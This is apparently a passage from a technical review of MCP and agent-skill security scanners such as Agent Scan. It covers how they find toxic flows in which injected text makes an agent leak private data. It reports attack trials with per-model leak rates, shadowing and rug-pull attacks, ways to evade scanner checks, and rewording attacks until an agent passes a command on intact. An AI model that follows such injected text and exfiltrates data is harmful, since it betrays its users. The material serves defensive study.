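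In the most worrying change, 370 servers (4.2% of those with several versions) kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan supposes that most of these moves were routine and doesn't claim that any was malicious. But whoever runs the new host receives every argument the agent passes to that server's tools. If an attacker controls the host, every tool that accepts free text becomes an outbound sink, whatever its previous label. The protocol doesn't notify clients of the move if they have already installed the server.

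Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. Carelessness could well explain this correlation, but a scanner can still easily use silent changes to decide which servers to check again. The checksums that guard against rug pulls can also help keep labels current, if a scanner discards a tool's labels whenever its checksum changes. Kraishan recommends that clients also record a server's host and a checksum of its packages on first use and alert the user to any difference. Together these checks would catch a rewritten tool description, a replaced package or a redirected address, but not new code that the operator of a remote server installs behind the same description and address.

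## What do the open-source scanners check?

Most security scanners for MCP servers examine one server or tool at a time. They can find a poisoned description or a bug in the code this way, but a toxic flow can run through several non-malicious servers, and a scanner has to compare them to find it. Invariant Labs built that comparison into MCP-scan, which Snyk now publishes as Agent Scan. According to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*, an assessment of the tool, the old mcp-scan package now just installs Agent Scan and passes commands on to it.

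### How Agent Scan works

Agent Scan is a command-line program written in Python. A user first signs up with Snyk and gets an access token. According to Snyk's documentation, a scan then goes as follows:

1. The program searches for the configuration files of 14 applications, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, and for Agent Skills. The user can instead name one file to scan.
2. It asks permission to contact each MCP server it has found. If the user agrees, it starts the server as a program on the same machine or connects to it over the network.
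3. It asks the server for its tools and their descriptions. By default it gives up if the server doesn't respond within ten seconds.
4. It runs some checks on the user's machine and sends information about the tools, servers and skills to Snyk's analysis service.
5. It prints a report as text or as JSON, a structured format that other programs can read.

Developers can add the scan to an automated build and have the build fail while findings remain. Security teams can also scan all of a company's computers regularly and collect the results in Evo, Snyk's commercial platform. Regular scans help keep labels up to date, since a new tool in an existing server shows up at the next scan.

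### Tools that the scan leaves out

A scanner can't check combinations of tools that it hasn't found. Snyk publishes a table of what its scanner, Agent Scan, can find in each application. In Cursor and Codex, Agent Scan finds MCP servers wherever the application allows them. In Claude Desktop, it finds the servers in the user's configuration file but not those that come with extensions. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, it finds the servers in the user's own settings but not those in a project's. In Amp, another coding agent, it finds some skills but no servers.

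Suppose a Claude Desktop user's configuration file lists the web server and the file server from the eight-tool example, and the user has installed the mail server as an extension. The scan finds only fetch, read_file and write_file. If the analysis doesn't count fetch as a sink, it reports nothing, even though the agent could email any file on the computer to a stranger.

The analysis also omits any server that fails to start or that the user declines to run. Agent Scan records each refusal as an error, so a careful reader can see that the report is incomplete. Unattended scans can leave out more servers. According to Snyk, they contact remote servers automatically but don't start local ones unless someone sets `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`. Servers that read a user's files usually run locally. If a user has a remote web server and a local file server, the scan could therefore find untrusted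 sources and a sink but no private-data holder, and the result would look safe.

Tools built into the host application are harder to account for, because no MCP server lists them. Agent Scan sends Snyk details of the application, so Snyk's analysis service could in principle include Claude Code's shell in its analysis. Snyk doesn't claim in its README that the service does this. To label the shell correctly, the service would also need the user's sandbox and network settings.

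One agent's tools can also come from several configuration files. Claude Code, for example, combines servers from the user's settings with servers from the current project. Agent Scan 0.5 groups its JSON results by file. If it also searched for toxic flows file by file, it would miss a flow between a web reader in one file and a mail server in another. Scanning only a single named file certainly carries that risk.

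### What runs on the user's machine and what runs at Snyk

Snyk publishes Agent Scan's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Anyone can read how the program finds configurations, starts servers and prints its report, but Snyk doesn't accept outside contributions.

The open code covers much less of the labelling. Snyk says that Agent Scan combines local checks with calls to its analysis service, but doesn't say in the README which findings come from each, or how the service decides that a tool is a sink. The program sends tool names and descriptions to the service, so the roles most likely come from there. The Invariant Labs reference for issue codes includes an error, X001, for scans that could not reach the service.

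A wrong label from Agent Scan is hard to trace because the user sees the finding but not the rule behind it. Running the same version twice may also give different results, because Snyk can change the service without changing the program. The scan also sends Snyk a description of the company's tools, which for internal servers may reveal the names and purposes of confidential systems.

Snyk says that version 0.6 and later of the program removes secrets before sending data, which includes server configurations, skill contents and application details. It also says the program doesn't store or log the contents of tool calls. The service could use the configuration to recognise some limits, such as a setting that offers only read-only tools. The configuration would not show a rule on the company's mail server that blocks outside recipients, so send_mail would keep its sink label.

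Users who don't want to send this information can run the `inspect` command, which prints the tool descriptions without analysing them. They can then assign the roles by hand or with a model of their choice, and check whether U, P and S are all non-empty. Assigning the roles is most of the work, since the check across servers takes only a few lines of code. Agent Scan can also send analysis requests to another address, but an organisation that used this option would have to build its own analysis service.

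### From issue codes to risk indicators

Until the summer of 2026, Agent Scan reported its findings as codes. In Invariant Labs' reference, codes beginning with E mark serious problems, such as a prompt injection in a tool's description, and those beginning with W mark warnings, such as a description that has changed since the last scan. Codes beginning with X mark a failure of the scan. TF001 marks a data-leak flow, which requires all three roles, and TF002 marks a destructive flow, which requires only an untrusted source and an irreversible tool.

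E002 applies when a tool's description refers to a tool on another server, as in the shadowing attack that redirected a user's emails. It is not a toxic-flow check. A program can find such a reference by reading one description, but the tool descriptions in a TF001 flow don't have to mention each other.

The reference gives skills separate codes. For example, W011 marks a skill that reads public web pages or social media, in effect labelling it an untrusted source. The definitions of TF001 and TF002 mention only tools. An agent that reads strangers' posts through a skill, and has access to private files and a mail account through MCP servers, has all three roles, but under those definitions the scanner may not combine them.

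The documentation changed several times in 2026, and it is not always consistent about toxic flows.

| Version | Toxic flows in Snyk's documentation | Permission before starting a local server |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4.5 | an option, `--full-toxic-flows`, shows every tool that could take part; by default only three appear | not described |
| 0.4.16 | listed among the threats the program scans for; the option is gone from the list | no |
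| 0.5.0 | listed among the threats; the option is still absent | yes |
| 0.6 and later | not named in the summary; the program reports scored risk indicators | yes, and for remote servers too |

The option to show every tool was therefore gone from the list before version 0.5, although Snyk's instructions for trying the scanner on a deliberately vulnerable server still used it in 0.5.0. Snyk still listed toxic flows among the threats that 0.5 covers, so the missing option doesn't mean that the check itself was removed.

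Other evidence suggests that 0.5 may not report toxic flows. GearScope (2026), a review dated 22 May, counted 15 types of finding in Snyk's documentation of issue codes and sorted them into compromised servers, compromised skills and vulnerable skills, but did not name toxic flows among them. A copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms from April does link to an entry for toxic flows among the issue codes. GearScope may have left the entry out, or Snyk may have moved it between April and May. In either case, a 0.5 report without a TF code is weak evidence that a configuration has no toxic flow.

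Version 0.6.0, released in mid-August 2026, replaced the codes with scored risk indicators. Snyk says these cover threats such as malicious skills, destructive capabilities, prompt injection and exposure to untrusted or private data. These are only examples, so Snyk may still check for toxic flows even though the list omits them. The listed threats differ from a toxic flow, which is a property of several components together. Exposure to private data, for example, describes a single component.

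A reader could combine the indicators by hand. A configuration with exposure to untrusted data and a destructive capability meets the definition of TF002. TF001 also requires knowing which tools can send data out, and none of Snyk's examples covers that role. Adding up the scores doesn't help, because fetch, read_file and send_mail might each reasonably get a modest score when none is dangerous alone, yet an agent with all three can leak a salary file.

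Snyk warns that the format may change again. It announced in its *Product Updates* that the `agent-scan` command in its main security program now also reports risk indicators, and it told users to update any scripts that read the old codes. Snyk still calls this command experimental. For the separate Agent Scan program, it advises against building production systems that depend on particular names or fields in the output. Snyk describes the version behind Evo as stable but says Evo may show different results. Teams that need the old codes can still install 0.5.17, though Snyk plans to retire that release line.

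Because it is unclear what a given version reports, the most useful thing a user can do is test the scanner on a configuration with a known answer. The user can put fetch, read_file and send_mail in one file and scan it. A scanner that searches for data-leak flows should report one. If the warning disappears when the user removes send_mail and scans again, the scanner was counting send_mail as the only sink. If it stays, the scanner probably counts fetch as a sink too. If neither scan produces a warning about the combination, the absence of one in the user's real configuration is not evidence that the configuration has no such flow. Splitting the three tools between a user-level file and a project-level file would show whether the scanner combines files.

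### Starting a server in order to scan it

Agent Scan has to start a local server to read the server's tool list, so scanning a stranger's configuration to check whether it is safe may run a malicious program.

Santilli reported this problem to Snyk in February 2026 (*Execute First, Ask Never*). He showed that version 0.4.3 ran the commands in a configuration file without displaying them or asking permission, and hid the output of the programs it started. In his test, a harmful command ran with the user's full privileges, and the scanner then reported only that the server could not start.

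Snyk reproduced the behaviour in April but at first closed the report as an accepted risk, arguing that its main security program also runs code while it examines a project. Santilli replied that the comparison fails because that program runs build software as a side effect of working out a project's dependencies, whereas people use Agent Scan to decide whether to trust a configuration. A day after closing the report, Snyk reopened it and agreed to ask users before running servers, show the servers' output and document the risk. The permission prompt appears in Snyk's documentation for 0.5.0 but not in its documentation for 0.4.16.

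Santilli had worked at Snyk for four years, including two in its security group, and his post is his own account of the exchange. His case is strongest for a configuration the user has just downloaded. Scanning servers that are already installed adds little danger, because the host application starts the same programs whenever it opens. His second complaint is that, when run without arguments, the scanner started every server in his Cursor configuration and sent their tool descriptions to the analysis service, again without asking. Starting them was probably harmless in most cases, but the user had no chance to refuse the data transfer.

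The prompt in version 0.5 shows the server's name, the command and the names of its environment variables, with secret values hidden. This helps when a command is obviously malicious, but less with the usual command, which downloads and starts a named package, because the command doesn't show what the package will do. People also approve prompts too easily, as Anthropic's August study found. Snyk also advises scanning unfamiliar configurations inside a container or virtual machine, which offers better protection.

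In a sandbox, though, a server may not start without the login or database it needs, and the scan will then miss its tools. A malicious server can also give the scanner a harmless list of tools and give the agent a different one later, so even a scan that runs safely can produce the wrong labels.

Remote servers don't run on the user's machine, but contacting them carries a smaller risk of the same kind, because a configuration can name an address inside the user's network. Version 0.6 and later also prompt the user before contacting these servers. They block connections to the metadata addresses where cloud computers can obtain their own credentials, and they don't follow redirects. Snyk acknowledges that an attacker who controls a server's domain name can still get around the address check, because the program looks up the address once to check it and again to connect. The attacker can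 return a safe address the first time and a forbidden one the second.

Santilli would prefer that scanners, by default, run nothing from a file the user gives them to evaluate. They would first inspect the command and flag known bad patterns, then run the server only if the user asks for a deeper check. For toxic flows, this default would often produce no tool list, because a configuration file usually names a package and its settings, not its tools. The scanner would have to fetch the package's code or a published list of its tools before it could label anything.

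### Scanners that examine one tool or server

Cisco's mcp-scanner checks the text of a server's tools, prompts and resources for malicious content, using pattern rules, a language model or Cisco's online service. It looks for tool poisoning, but because it examines each tool separately, it misses flows like the Pacman attack.

The mcp-sec-audit scanner by Huang and colleagues checks what a server can do, using a keyword search and, optionally, running the server in a container to observe it. A capability such as network access is close to a role, so a user could reuse the findings as rough labels. However, the scanner assesses a single server and doesn't check what that server adds to the others in a configuration.

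Agent Audit works at a finer level, tracing tainted data through the Python code behind a tool. The paths it finds are usually bugs, and a bug can change a tool's roles. Suppose a tool named convert_image takes a file name and inserts it, unchecked, into a shell command. An attacker who persuades the agent to pass a specially written file name can run any command, so the tool has all three roles, subject to the same limits on files and network as any other shell. A scanner that reads only descriptions would give the tool no role, or perhaps only that of a private-data holder.

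Such problems are not rare. Researchers used MCP-BiFlow, a system that traces data through the code of MCP servers, to find 118 confirmed vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Each path lies within one server's code, and a single path may be enough to make that server dangerous whatever else the agent has. A configuration can also contain a toxic flow even if every server's code is free of bugs, so the number of vulnerable paths doesn't indicate the number of toxic flows, or vice versa.

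A code scanner can find roles that a tool's description leaves out, and a combination check can then test whether those roles complete a flow. Users currently have to connect the two by hand, for instance by marking convert_image as a shell and repeating the three-question test.

### Scanners that look across tools

Few other tools compute combinations. AgentFlow does so for programs built on an agent framework, but its query leaves out private data, so its reports are closer to TF002 findings than to TF001 findings.

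*Les Dissonances*, a study of agents with many tools, introduces Chord, a dynamic scanner that runs agents to test for an attack the researchers call cross-tool harvesting and polluting. In this attack, a malicious tool gets into a task alongside a legitimate one, then collects or corrupts the legitimate tool's data. The researchers ran Chord on tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, and found that most of the tools were vulnerable.

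That result depends on an attacker having already put a malicious tool into the agent. If that tool gets the agent to call it after read_mail and pass the user's messages as an argument, read_mail supplies the private data and the malicious tool can send it out. Almost any useful tool can be exploited this way, so it is unsurprising that read_mail is vulnerable. Toxic-flow analysis assumes that none of the tools are malicious and that the attacker controls only some of the content. An agent with read_mail and no outbound sink would pass that analysis but could still fail Chord's test, because Chord adds a malicious tool that can act as the sink.

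Another open-source project, koda-ai-studio's *agent-bom*, builds a graph of an organisation's agents, servers, packages and credentials. When a package turns out to have a vulnerability, a security team can use such a graph to find which agents use it. Finding toxic flows requires knowing what each tool reads and where it can send data, which such a graph doesn't necessarily include.

| Scanner | Input | Where the labels come from | Combines tools? | Runs the servers? | Output |
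|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Scan 0.5 | configuration files, tool descriptions, skills | local checks and Snyk's service | yes, according to the README | yes, with permission | issue codes |
| Agent Scan 0.6 and later | the same | the same | not stated in the summary | yes, with permission | scored risk indicators |
| Cisco mcp-scanner | tools, prompts and resources | pattern rules, a model or Cisco's service | no | yes, for local servers | suspicious content in each item |
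| mcp-sec-audit | server code and descriptions | keywords | no | only in its dynamic mode | risk level and suggested restrictions |
| Agent Audit | Python code of tools | data flow from arguments to dangerous operations | no | no | findings with a confidence level |
| MCP-BiFlow | code of one server | data flow inside the server | no | no, it reads the code | vulnerable paths |
| AgentFlow | source code of an agent program | links declared in the code | yes | no | sensitive tools a prompt can influence |
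| Chord | a tool placed in a test agent | observed behaviour | yes, with an added malicious tool | yes, it runs the tools | whether another tool can take or corrupt data |

Agent Scan is the only scanner in the table that starts from an ordinary user's configuration and looks for all three roles across servers. Its labelling is also the hardest of the group for outsiders to examine.

### A test on malicious servers

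*When MCP Servers Attack*, a 2025 study, ran existing scanners on malicious MCP servers, and MCP-scan flagged only a few of them. The researchers treated the server's developer as the attacker and sorted possible attacks into 12 categories by which part of the server carries the malicious element. They built working examples and generated many more malicious servers automatically.

The test measured whether a scanner can recognise a malicious server, not how often it misses toxic flows. Much of a malicious server's behaviour is in its code, which a scanner that collects names and descriptions doesn't examine. Toxic-flow analysis tries to find data-exfiltration paths through servers that are what they appear to be, so a scanner could do badly on one task and well on the other.

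The test still matters for toxic-flow analysis because a user might rely on the scanner's other checks to weed out servers with dishonest descriptions before it labels their tools. If those checks miss most malicious servers, a clean toxic-flow result depends on the honesty of the servers' developers, which the scan has not established. The test covered the 2025 scanner, however, and Snyk has since changed both the program and its analysis service.

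A fair test would use honest servers and sets of tools whose toxic flows are already known. The eight-tool example could serve as a small test. Of its 256 possible subsets, 162 contain all three roles and 94 do not, so a tester could scan every subset and count the missed flows and false warnings. A serious test would need many more tools, which is difficult because only part of the scanner is an open program and the rest is an online service. Snyk treats large-scale scanning through its standard service as abuse and blocks the accounts of people who do it, though it offers separate access on request. An independent researcher would therefore need Snyk's cooperation to measure its scanner properly.

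## How many of the warnings are false alarms?

Anyone measuring the false-alarm rate of a toxic-flow scanner first has to decide what counts as false. Take the warning about read_mail and send_mail, the pair that could let a stranger's email make the agent send out the user's other messages. A user could call it a false alarm for four different reasons:

1. A label is wrong. The tool named send_mail only shows a notification on the user's own screen, so it is not a sink.
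2. The labels are right, but no data can pass. The two tools belong to separate agents that share nothing, or a fixed workflow always sends its message before it reads any mail.
3. The path exists, but the model refuses to follow the stranger's instructions.
4. The path works, but the user accepts it. A shopkeeper who wants an agent to answer customers' mail knows the danger and keeps both tools.

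The rate depends heavily on which reasons count. Suppose a scanner warns about 100 configurations and a reviewer goes through them all, with these invented results:

| Reason for calling a warning false | Warnings it removes | Running false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| a label is wrong | 15 | 15% |
| no data can pass | 20 | 35% |
| the model refuses | 40 | 75% |
| the user accepts the risk | 15 | 90% |

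The scanner's developer could truthfully report 15%, and an irritated customer could truthfully report 90%.

Only the first two reasons are errors by the scanner's own standard, because a static scan is meant to show only that a dangerous sequence is possible. These two can be hard to tell apart. If a company's mail server blocks outside recipients, one reviewer will say that send_mail has the wrong label and another that the label is right but the path is closed. Both will count the warning as false. The third reason is the hardest to settle, because the user can replace the model and the attacker can change the wording. The fourth is a decision about risk, and the danger remains after the shopkeeper accepts it.

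Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for toxic-flow warnings under any of these definitions. *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) comes closest, with a review of three warnings. They came from mcp-audit, a different scanner from the mcp-sec-audit described earlier, which flagged combinations such as file reading with a shell and a shell with network access. All three were on a demo server built to demonstrate every capability, and Cankurt treated them as an illustration of the check, so they can't give a rate. The available evidence is therefore indirect. It includes attack trials, which bear on the third reason, and false-alarm rates for scanners that look for something else.

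### Ten flows, ten attempts each

After their census of MCP servers, Zhao and colleagues tested some of the possible flows they had found. They picked ten popular tools for each role and joined them into ten chains. Nine chains combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth used only tools from a Microsoft 365 server. They planted text telling the agent to collect private data with the second tool and send it out with the third, then made an ordinary request in Cursor, such as to fetch a certain page. Cursor ran without confirmation prompts and selected the model automatically.

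| Untrusted source | Private-data holder | Outbound sink | Leaks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| web page (fetch) | local file | Gmail message | 8 |
| web page (Playwright) | DesktopCommander settings | Notion page | 7 |
| web page (HAL) | Excel file | Feishu document | 6 |
| web page (Web Fetcher) | Slack history | instantly campaign | 4 |
| Gmail message | DesktopCommander's recent tool calls | issue (Mcp-Proxy) | 3 |
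| Microsoft 365 mail | Microsoft 365 mail | Microsoft 365 mail | 3 |
| web page (GitMCP) | environment variables | Slack message | 2 |
| web page (FireCrawl) | Linear projects | monday.com item | 2 |
| web page (Web Research) | SQL database | Linear issue | 1 |
| web page (Bright Data) | monday.com board | Discogs folder | 0 |

Nine of the ten chains leaked at least once, so if each chain counts as one warning, at most one warning in ten was false. If each attempt counts separately, the false-alarm rate is 64%, because 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Counting by chain suits warnings better, because planted text stays in place and the agent may read it many times. If each reading independently had the 10% chance of leaking seen in the SQL chain, the chance of at least one leak in seven readings would be about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷).

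The failed chain would have required the agent to read a web page, look up a work plan and put the result in the name of a folder in a record collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it is hard to get the model to combine such unrelated tools, and that related tools leak more often. The table supports this only in part. Linear and monday.com both manage projects, yet that chain leaked only twice, and the Microsoft 365 chain, which handled only mail, leaked three times. Zero leaks in ten attempts is also compatible with a true rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), so there is little evidence to justify a scanner dropping warnings about unrelated tools.

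The trials may overstate the danger because the researchers knew which tools the agent had and wrote the planted text to steer it towards them. A real attacker would often have to guess the tools or write more general instructions. But the trials may also understate it because the researchers didn't revise the text when an attack failed.

### Does a refusal make the warning false?

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the first chain in the table, which reads a web page, opens a local file and sends a Gmail message, and changed the model. They used five host applications and three styles of planted text (forceful, polite, and encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits). Each combination ran five times. Adding up their results gives these totals:

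| Model | Attempts | Leaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 53 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75 | 12 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75 | 11 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 0 | 0% |

The three tools and their labels were the same in every row, so a static scan would have given the same warning seven times. Under the third definition, that warning would have been correct five times and a false alarm twice.

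Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model behaves much the same in different applications. GPT-4.1 is an exception, since nine of its 12 leaks happened in Codex. A model's test results in one application may therefore not hold in another. When Cursor is set to choose the model automatically, the model that will read the next web page is unknown to both the user and a scanner.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their successors may well resist more attacks. No attack on Anthropic's newer models succeeded in its August 2026 tests, but those results are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 hostile messages would have about a one in three chance of getting a leak (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%), though the real rate could be far lower.

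Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result in *VIPER-MCP*. They built a system that finds bugs in MCP servers and confirms them by getting an agent to trigger them, and they tried five models as the agent on 130 servers with known bugs. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, the attack worked on 83 to 88 servers, whichever model was the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always declined to write such requests, but as the agent it carried them out on 83 servers. This shows that a model's refusals can depend on its role. The experiment doesn't measure resistance to injected text, because the requests arrived as the user's own text, which an agent is supposed to obey.

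Sun and colleagues also found that agents often rewrote a hostile argument into a harmless one, for instance by escaping its quotation marks, but that rewording the request could overcome this. In one case, their system reworded its request over eight rounds until the agent passed the command on intact and it took effect. The full system succeeded on 120 of the 130 servers, compared with 77 when it chose at random which earlier attempt to improve. An attack that fails five times with fixed wording might therefore succeed with better wording.

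A warning counts as false if the mail server blocks messages to outsiders, but it still counts as true if the model always refuses in tests. This is because an auditor can read the mail server's rule and work out which messages it lets through, while the evidence for a model is only test results, which cover the wordings the testers thought of. Until someone can bound a model's failure rate against attackers who adapt, its resistance is a good reason to treat a warning as less urgent, but not to delete it.

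### Rules that come close to a toxic flow

Most published false-alarm rates are for scanners that look for malicious or badly written code. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, describe a library of 163 Agent Skills for research. They wrote most of the skills and scan all of them with a third-party program. The August 2026 scan produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules that resemble a toxic-flow check accounted for 28 of the 34. They fire when one package both reads an environment variable and makes a network call.

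Environment variables often hold access keys, so the rules effectively look for a private-data holder and an outbound sink in the same package. But a skill that queries a scientific database has to log in by reading its own key and sending it to that database. The maintainers call this pattern a systematic false positive in their triage document. The sink label is wrong here because a call to one fixed service doesn't send data anywhere an attacker can read it. A toxic-flow scanner would make the same mistake if it labelled every tool with network access as a sink.

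Still, 28 out of 34 is not a measured false-alarm rate, because nobody had triaged the August findings when the paper appeared. The library's own maintainers had triaged an earlier scan, from July, and confirmed none of its 33 critical findings. Their explanation is plausible, since eight of the 11 skills with a critical finding openly name a credential-like variable in their headers.

Of the same scan's 988 findings, 449 concerned a pair or group of skills, and the most common rule flagged 301 pairs whose descriptions seemed to complement each other. According to Kassis and colleagues, the rule responds to shared function words, and one finding treated nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible relay chain. Toxic-flow analysis also produces long lists of combinations, but it requires the tools to have specific roles, which a reviewer can at least check.

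Cankurt's audit shows how much a scan's purpose affects its result. The pattern rules in Cisco's mcp-scanner raised 27 flags on 33 servers, and Cankurt judged six genuine, a false-alarm rate of 78%. Of the 21 rejected flags, eight were for ordinary instructions such as "You MUST call this function first", three were plain mistakes, and ten were for things a browser tool is supposed to do, such as running JavaScript or opening any address.

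Those ten are false alarms if the scanner is looking for malicious servers. But toxic-flow analysis is concerned with what a tool is meant to do, since even a browser tool that isn't malicious can send data to an attacker. One of the ten is a false alarm either way, because the scanner flagged a tool whose description says that it removes script tags. If the other nine counted as true, the false-alarm rate would fall from 21 in 27 (78%) to 12 in 27 (44%). The judgments come from one reviewer, whose table marks a warning about a Postgres tool as a false positive even though the list of genuine concerns includes it.

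### False alarms among the harmless, and among the warnings

Sun and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner on a larger scale, with GPT-5.4 reading the tool descriptions. The scanner flagged 32 of 130 servers that two experts had found free of the relevant bugs (24.6%) and missed 95 of the 130 servers that had them (73.1%). Another scanner, MCPSafetyScanner, flagged 43.1% of the servers without the bugs and missed 63.8% of the servers with them.

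This test covered bugs that let an attacker's input reach a dangerous operation in the server's code. It counted a tool that runs any command by design as harmless, but toxic-flow analysis would give that tool all three roles. Sun and colleagues attribute Cisco's false alarms to its tendency to mark legitimately powerful tools as unsafe, so some of the 32 flags might be correct warnings in a toxic-flow scan. The miss rate is high because many of the bugs are in code, which can't be checked by reading tool descriptions alone.

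The scanner flagged 24.6% of the harmless servers in the test. The chance that a given warning is wrong also depends on how common bugs are. Half the servers in the test had bugs, and 32 of the 67 flags, or 48%, were false. If only 50 of 1,000 servers had bugs, the same error rates would produce about 13 correct flags and 234 false ones, so about 95% of the flags would be false.

Toxic flows are probably different. If dangerous combinations are common among the configurations people scan, even a sloppy scanner's warnings will mostly be correct, because there are few harmless configurations for it to flag. A high share of correct warnings would then be weak evidence that the scanner's labels are accurate.

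The make-up of the test set also affects Kraishan's 56% precision figure for pattern rules, which weights every class of finding equally, however common it is, and counts undecidable cases as false. Correcting each class by its own precision lowers the share of servers with a high-severity finding from 11.1% to about 7.6%, which suggests that closer to a third than half of those servers were flagged in error.

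In tests on Agent Skills, false-alarm rates range from 0% to 82%. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the pattern-matching tool YARA flagged 82% of 60 benign skills, and Cisco's skill scanner flagged 55%. Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised the number of false alarms from about 33 to 40. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but its researchers had generated those skills to contain nothing malicious. Real skills read keys, call services and delete files for legitimate reasons. The paper also notes that deliberate overestimation, as in a fully connected tool graph, limits what an analysis misses but tends to add false alarms.

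A scanner can also avoid false alarms by hardly ever warning. In *MalTool* (2026), the malware-scanning service VirusTotal flagged no benign tools but missed nearly all the malicious ones.

### When scanners disagree

Scanners that looked for the same thing with moderate accuracy would flag many of the same items. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares the three scanners that ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, runs on its listings. One uses a language model, one analyses code and text statically, and the third is VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

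To find out which scanner was right, two annotators judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved disagreements by discussion. The table shows estimates for the full pool of 276 skills they sampled from.

| Scanner | Flags that were correct | Problem skills that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

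Between a quarter and a half of the flags were therefore false. The annotators would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed. Under the annotators' rules, a sensitive capability alone did not justify a flag. A skill that could read files and use the network would pass if it disclosed this and had adequate safeguards. By that standard, a warning about a working toxic flow among honest, well-documented tools might count as a false alarm.

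Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, found a similar pattern in 67,453 skills from the same registry. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either flagged, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. They argue that the scanners inspect different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry's final verdict rated malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which reasons about instructions and declared capabilities, flagged 7% of those skills but 75% of the ones rated only suspicious. The final verdict came from a language model that had seen the scanners' output, so these percentages are a better guide to which evidence influenced the verdict than to which scanner was right.

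Scanners agreed no better on the marketplace Skills.sh. *Context Matters* (2026) reports failure rates there of 3.8% for Socket's scanner, 7.7% for Snyk's and 13.8% for a third, while the researchers' own classifier, built on GPT-5.3, marked 27.3% as suspicious. The spread doesn't show which rate is right, but it makes a single scanner's pass or fail weak evidence. If a second scanner doesn't report the same toxic flow, that isn't evidence of a false alarm either, because it probably wasn't checking for flows.

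### Noise or an accurate description?

The complaint that people learn to ignore warnings about a shell would apply to all toxic-flow warnings if nearly every useful setup triggered one. Xiong and Zhang's figures give this some support. A text search found signs of at least one privileged capability, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the skills it could read. A warning that appeared for 85% of skills would convey only about 0.23 bits of information (log₂(1/0.85)) each time, compared with one bit for the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The 85% may be too high, because the search counts a web address in the text as a sign of network access. But even accurate warnings may not help someone choose between two skills if most skills trigger them.

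The opposing view is that the warning accurately describes a common risk. Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for SkillSpector's maker or for the OpenClaw Foundation, write that one of SkillSpector's findings often indicates "a meaningful blast radius rather than abuse". Blast radius here means the damage that could follow if something went wrong. The ten chains support this view more directly, because nine were random combinations of popular tools and eight of those leaked.

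How common the warning would be is partly a matter of arithmetic. In Zhao and colleagues' census, tests confirmed an untrusted source on 128 of 1,360 servers, a private-data holder on 155 and an outbound sink on 96. If a user picked five servers at random, and the roles fell independently, the chance of having all three would be

(1 − 0.906⁵) × (1 − 0.886⁵) × (1 − 0.929⁵) ≈ 5%.

With ten servers, the chance would be about 23%. These figures are too low for real users, because the census has gaps and because people choose servers that work together, such as mail with files. An unrestricted shell alone raises the chance to 100%. The complaint about noise is therefore strongest for coding agents and weaker for a chat application with a handful of servers, where only some configurations trigger a warning.

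A warning can be true without being useful, so two users can disagree about whether it is a false alarm. A user who reads the warnings as claims that a leak is possible will probably find few false alarms on a coding agent with unrestricted shell access. A user who reads them as demands to remove a tool will reject most of them and keep working. Ranking the warnings and suggesting a less disruptive fix than removing the tool would help the second user, but it wouldn't change how many of the warnings are false.

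Scanner developers could use a modest audit to measure how often the labels and paths are wrong. They would collect warnings from volunteers' real configurations, have people check the labels and paths without seeing the scanner's reasoning, and publish the share that failed each check. They would report attack trials against named models and users' decisions separately. A random sample of 200 warnings would estimate each rate to within about seven percentage points. Checking that many is feasible, since two of *MalTool*'s researchers each inspected 200 flagged tools by reading their code and descriptions.

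## How can a long list of warnings be ranked and acted on?

A scanner that printed every toxic flow in the eight-tool example would produce 24 warnings, but the user could clear them all by removing two tools. The list is long because *u* untrusted sources, *p* private-data holders and *s* outbound sinks in one shared context create *u* × *p* × *s* paths. A configuration with ten tools in each role has 1,000.

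If tools are listed by role, the number of entries is only the sum of the tools in each role, which is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 for the example and 30 for the larger configuration. One warning per configuration, followed by this list, loses no information, because any source, holder and sink on the list form a path. That warning is also more likely to be true than a warning about a single path.

### What long lists do to people

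The closest evidence on how people handle long lists of warnings comes from conventional code scanning, which is only an analogy. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL, a scanner that traces data through source code, on 167 versions of Java projects with known vulnerabilities. The ten noisiest rules raised 19,456 alerts that the researchers classed as false, which expanded into 52,024 separate paths and locations. One rule, about user input reaching log files, raised 60% of the alerts. The researchers cite earlier findings that most developers want a false-alarm rate below 15–20% before they will adopt a scanner, and that more than 76% of warnings can be irrelevant to real vulnerabilities.

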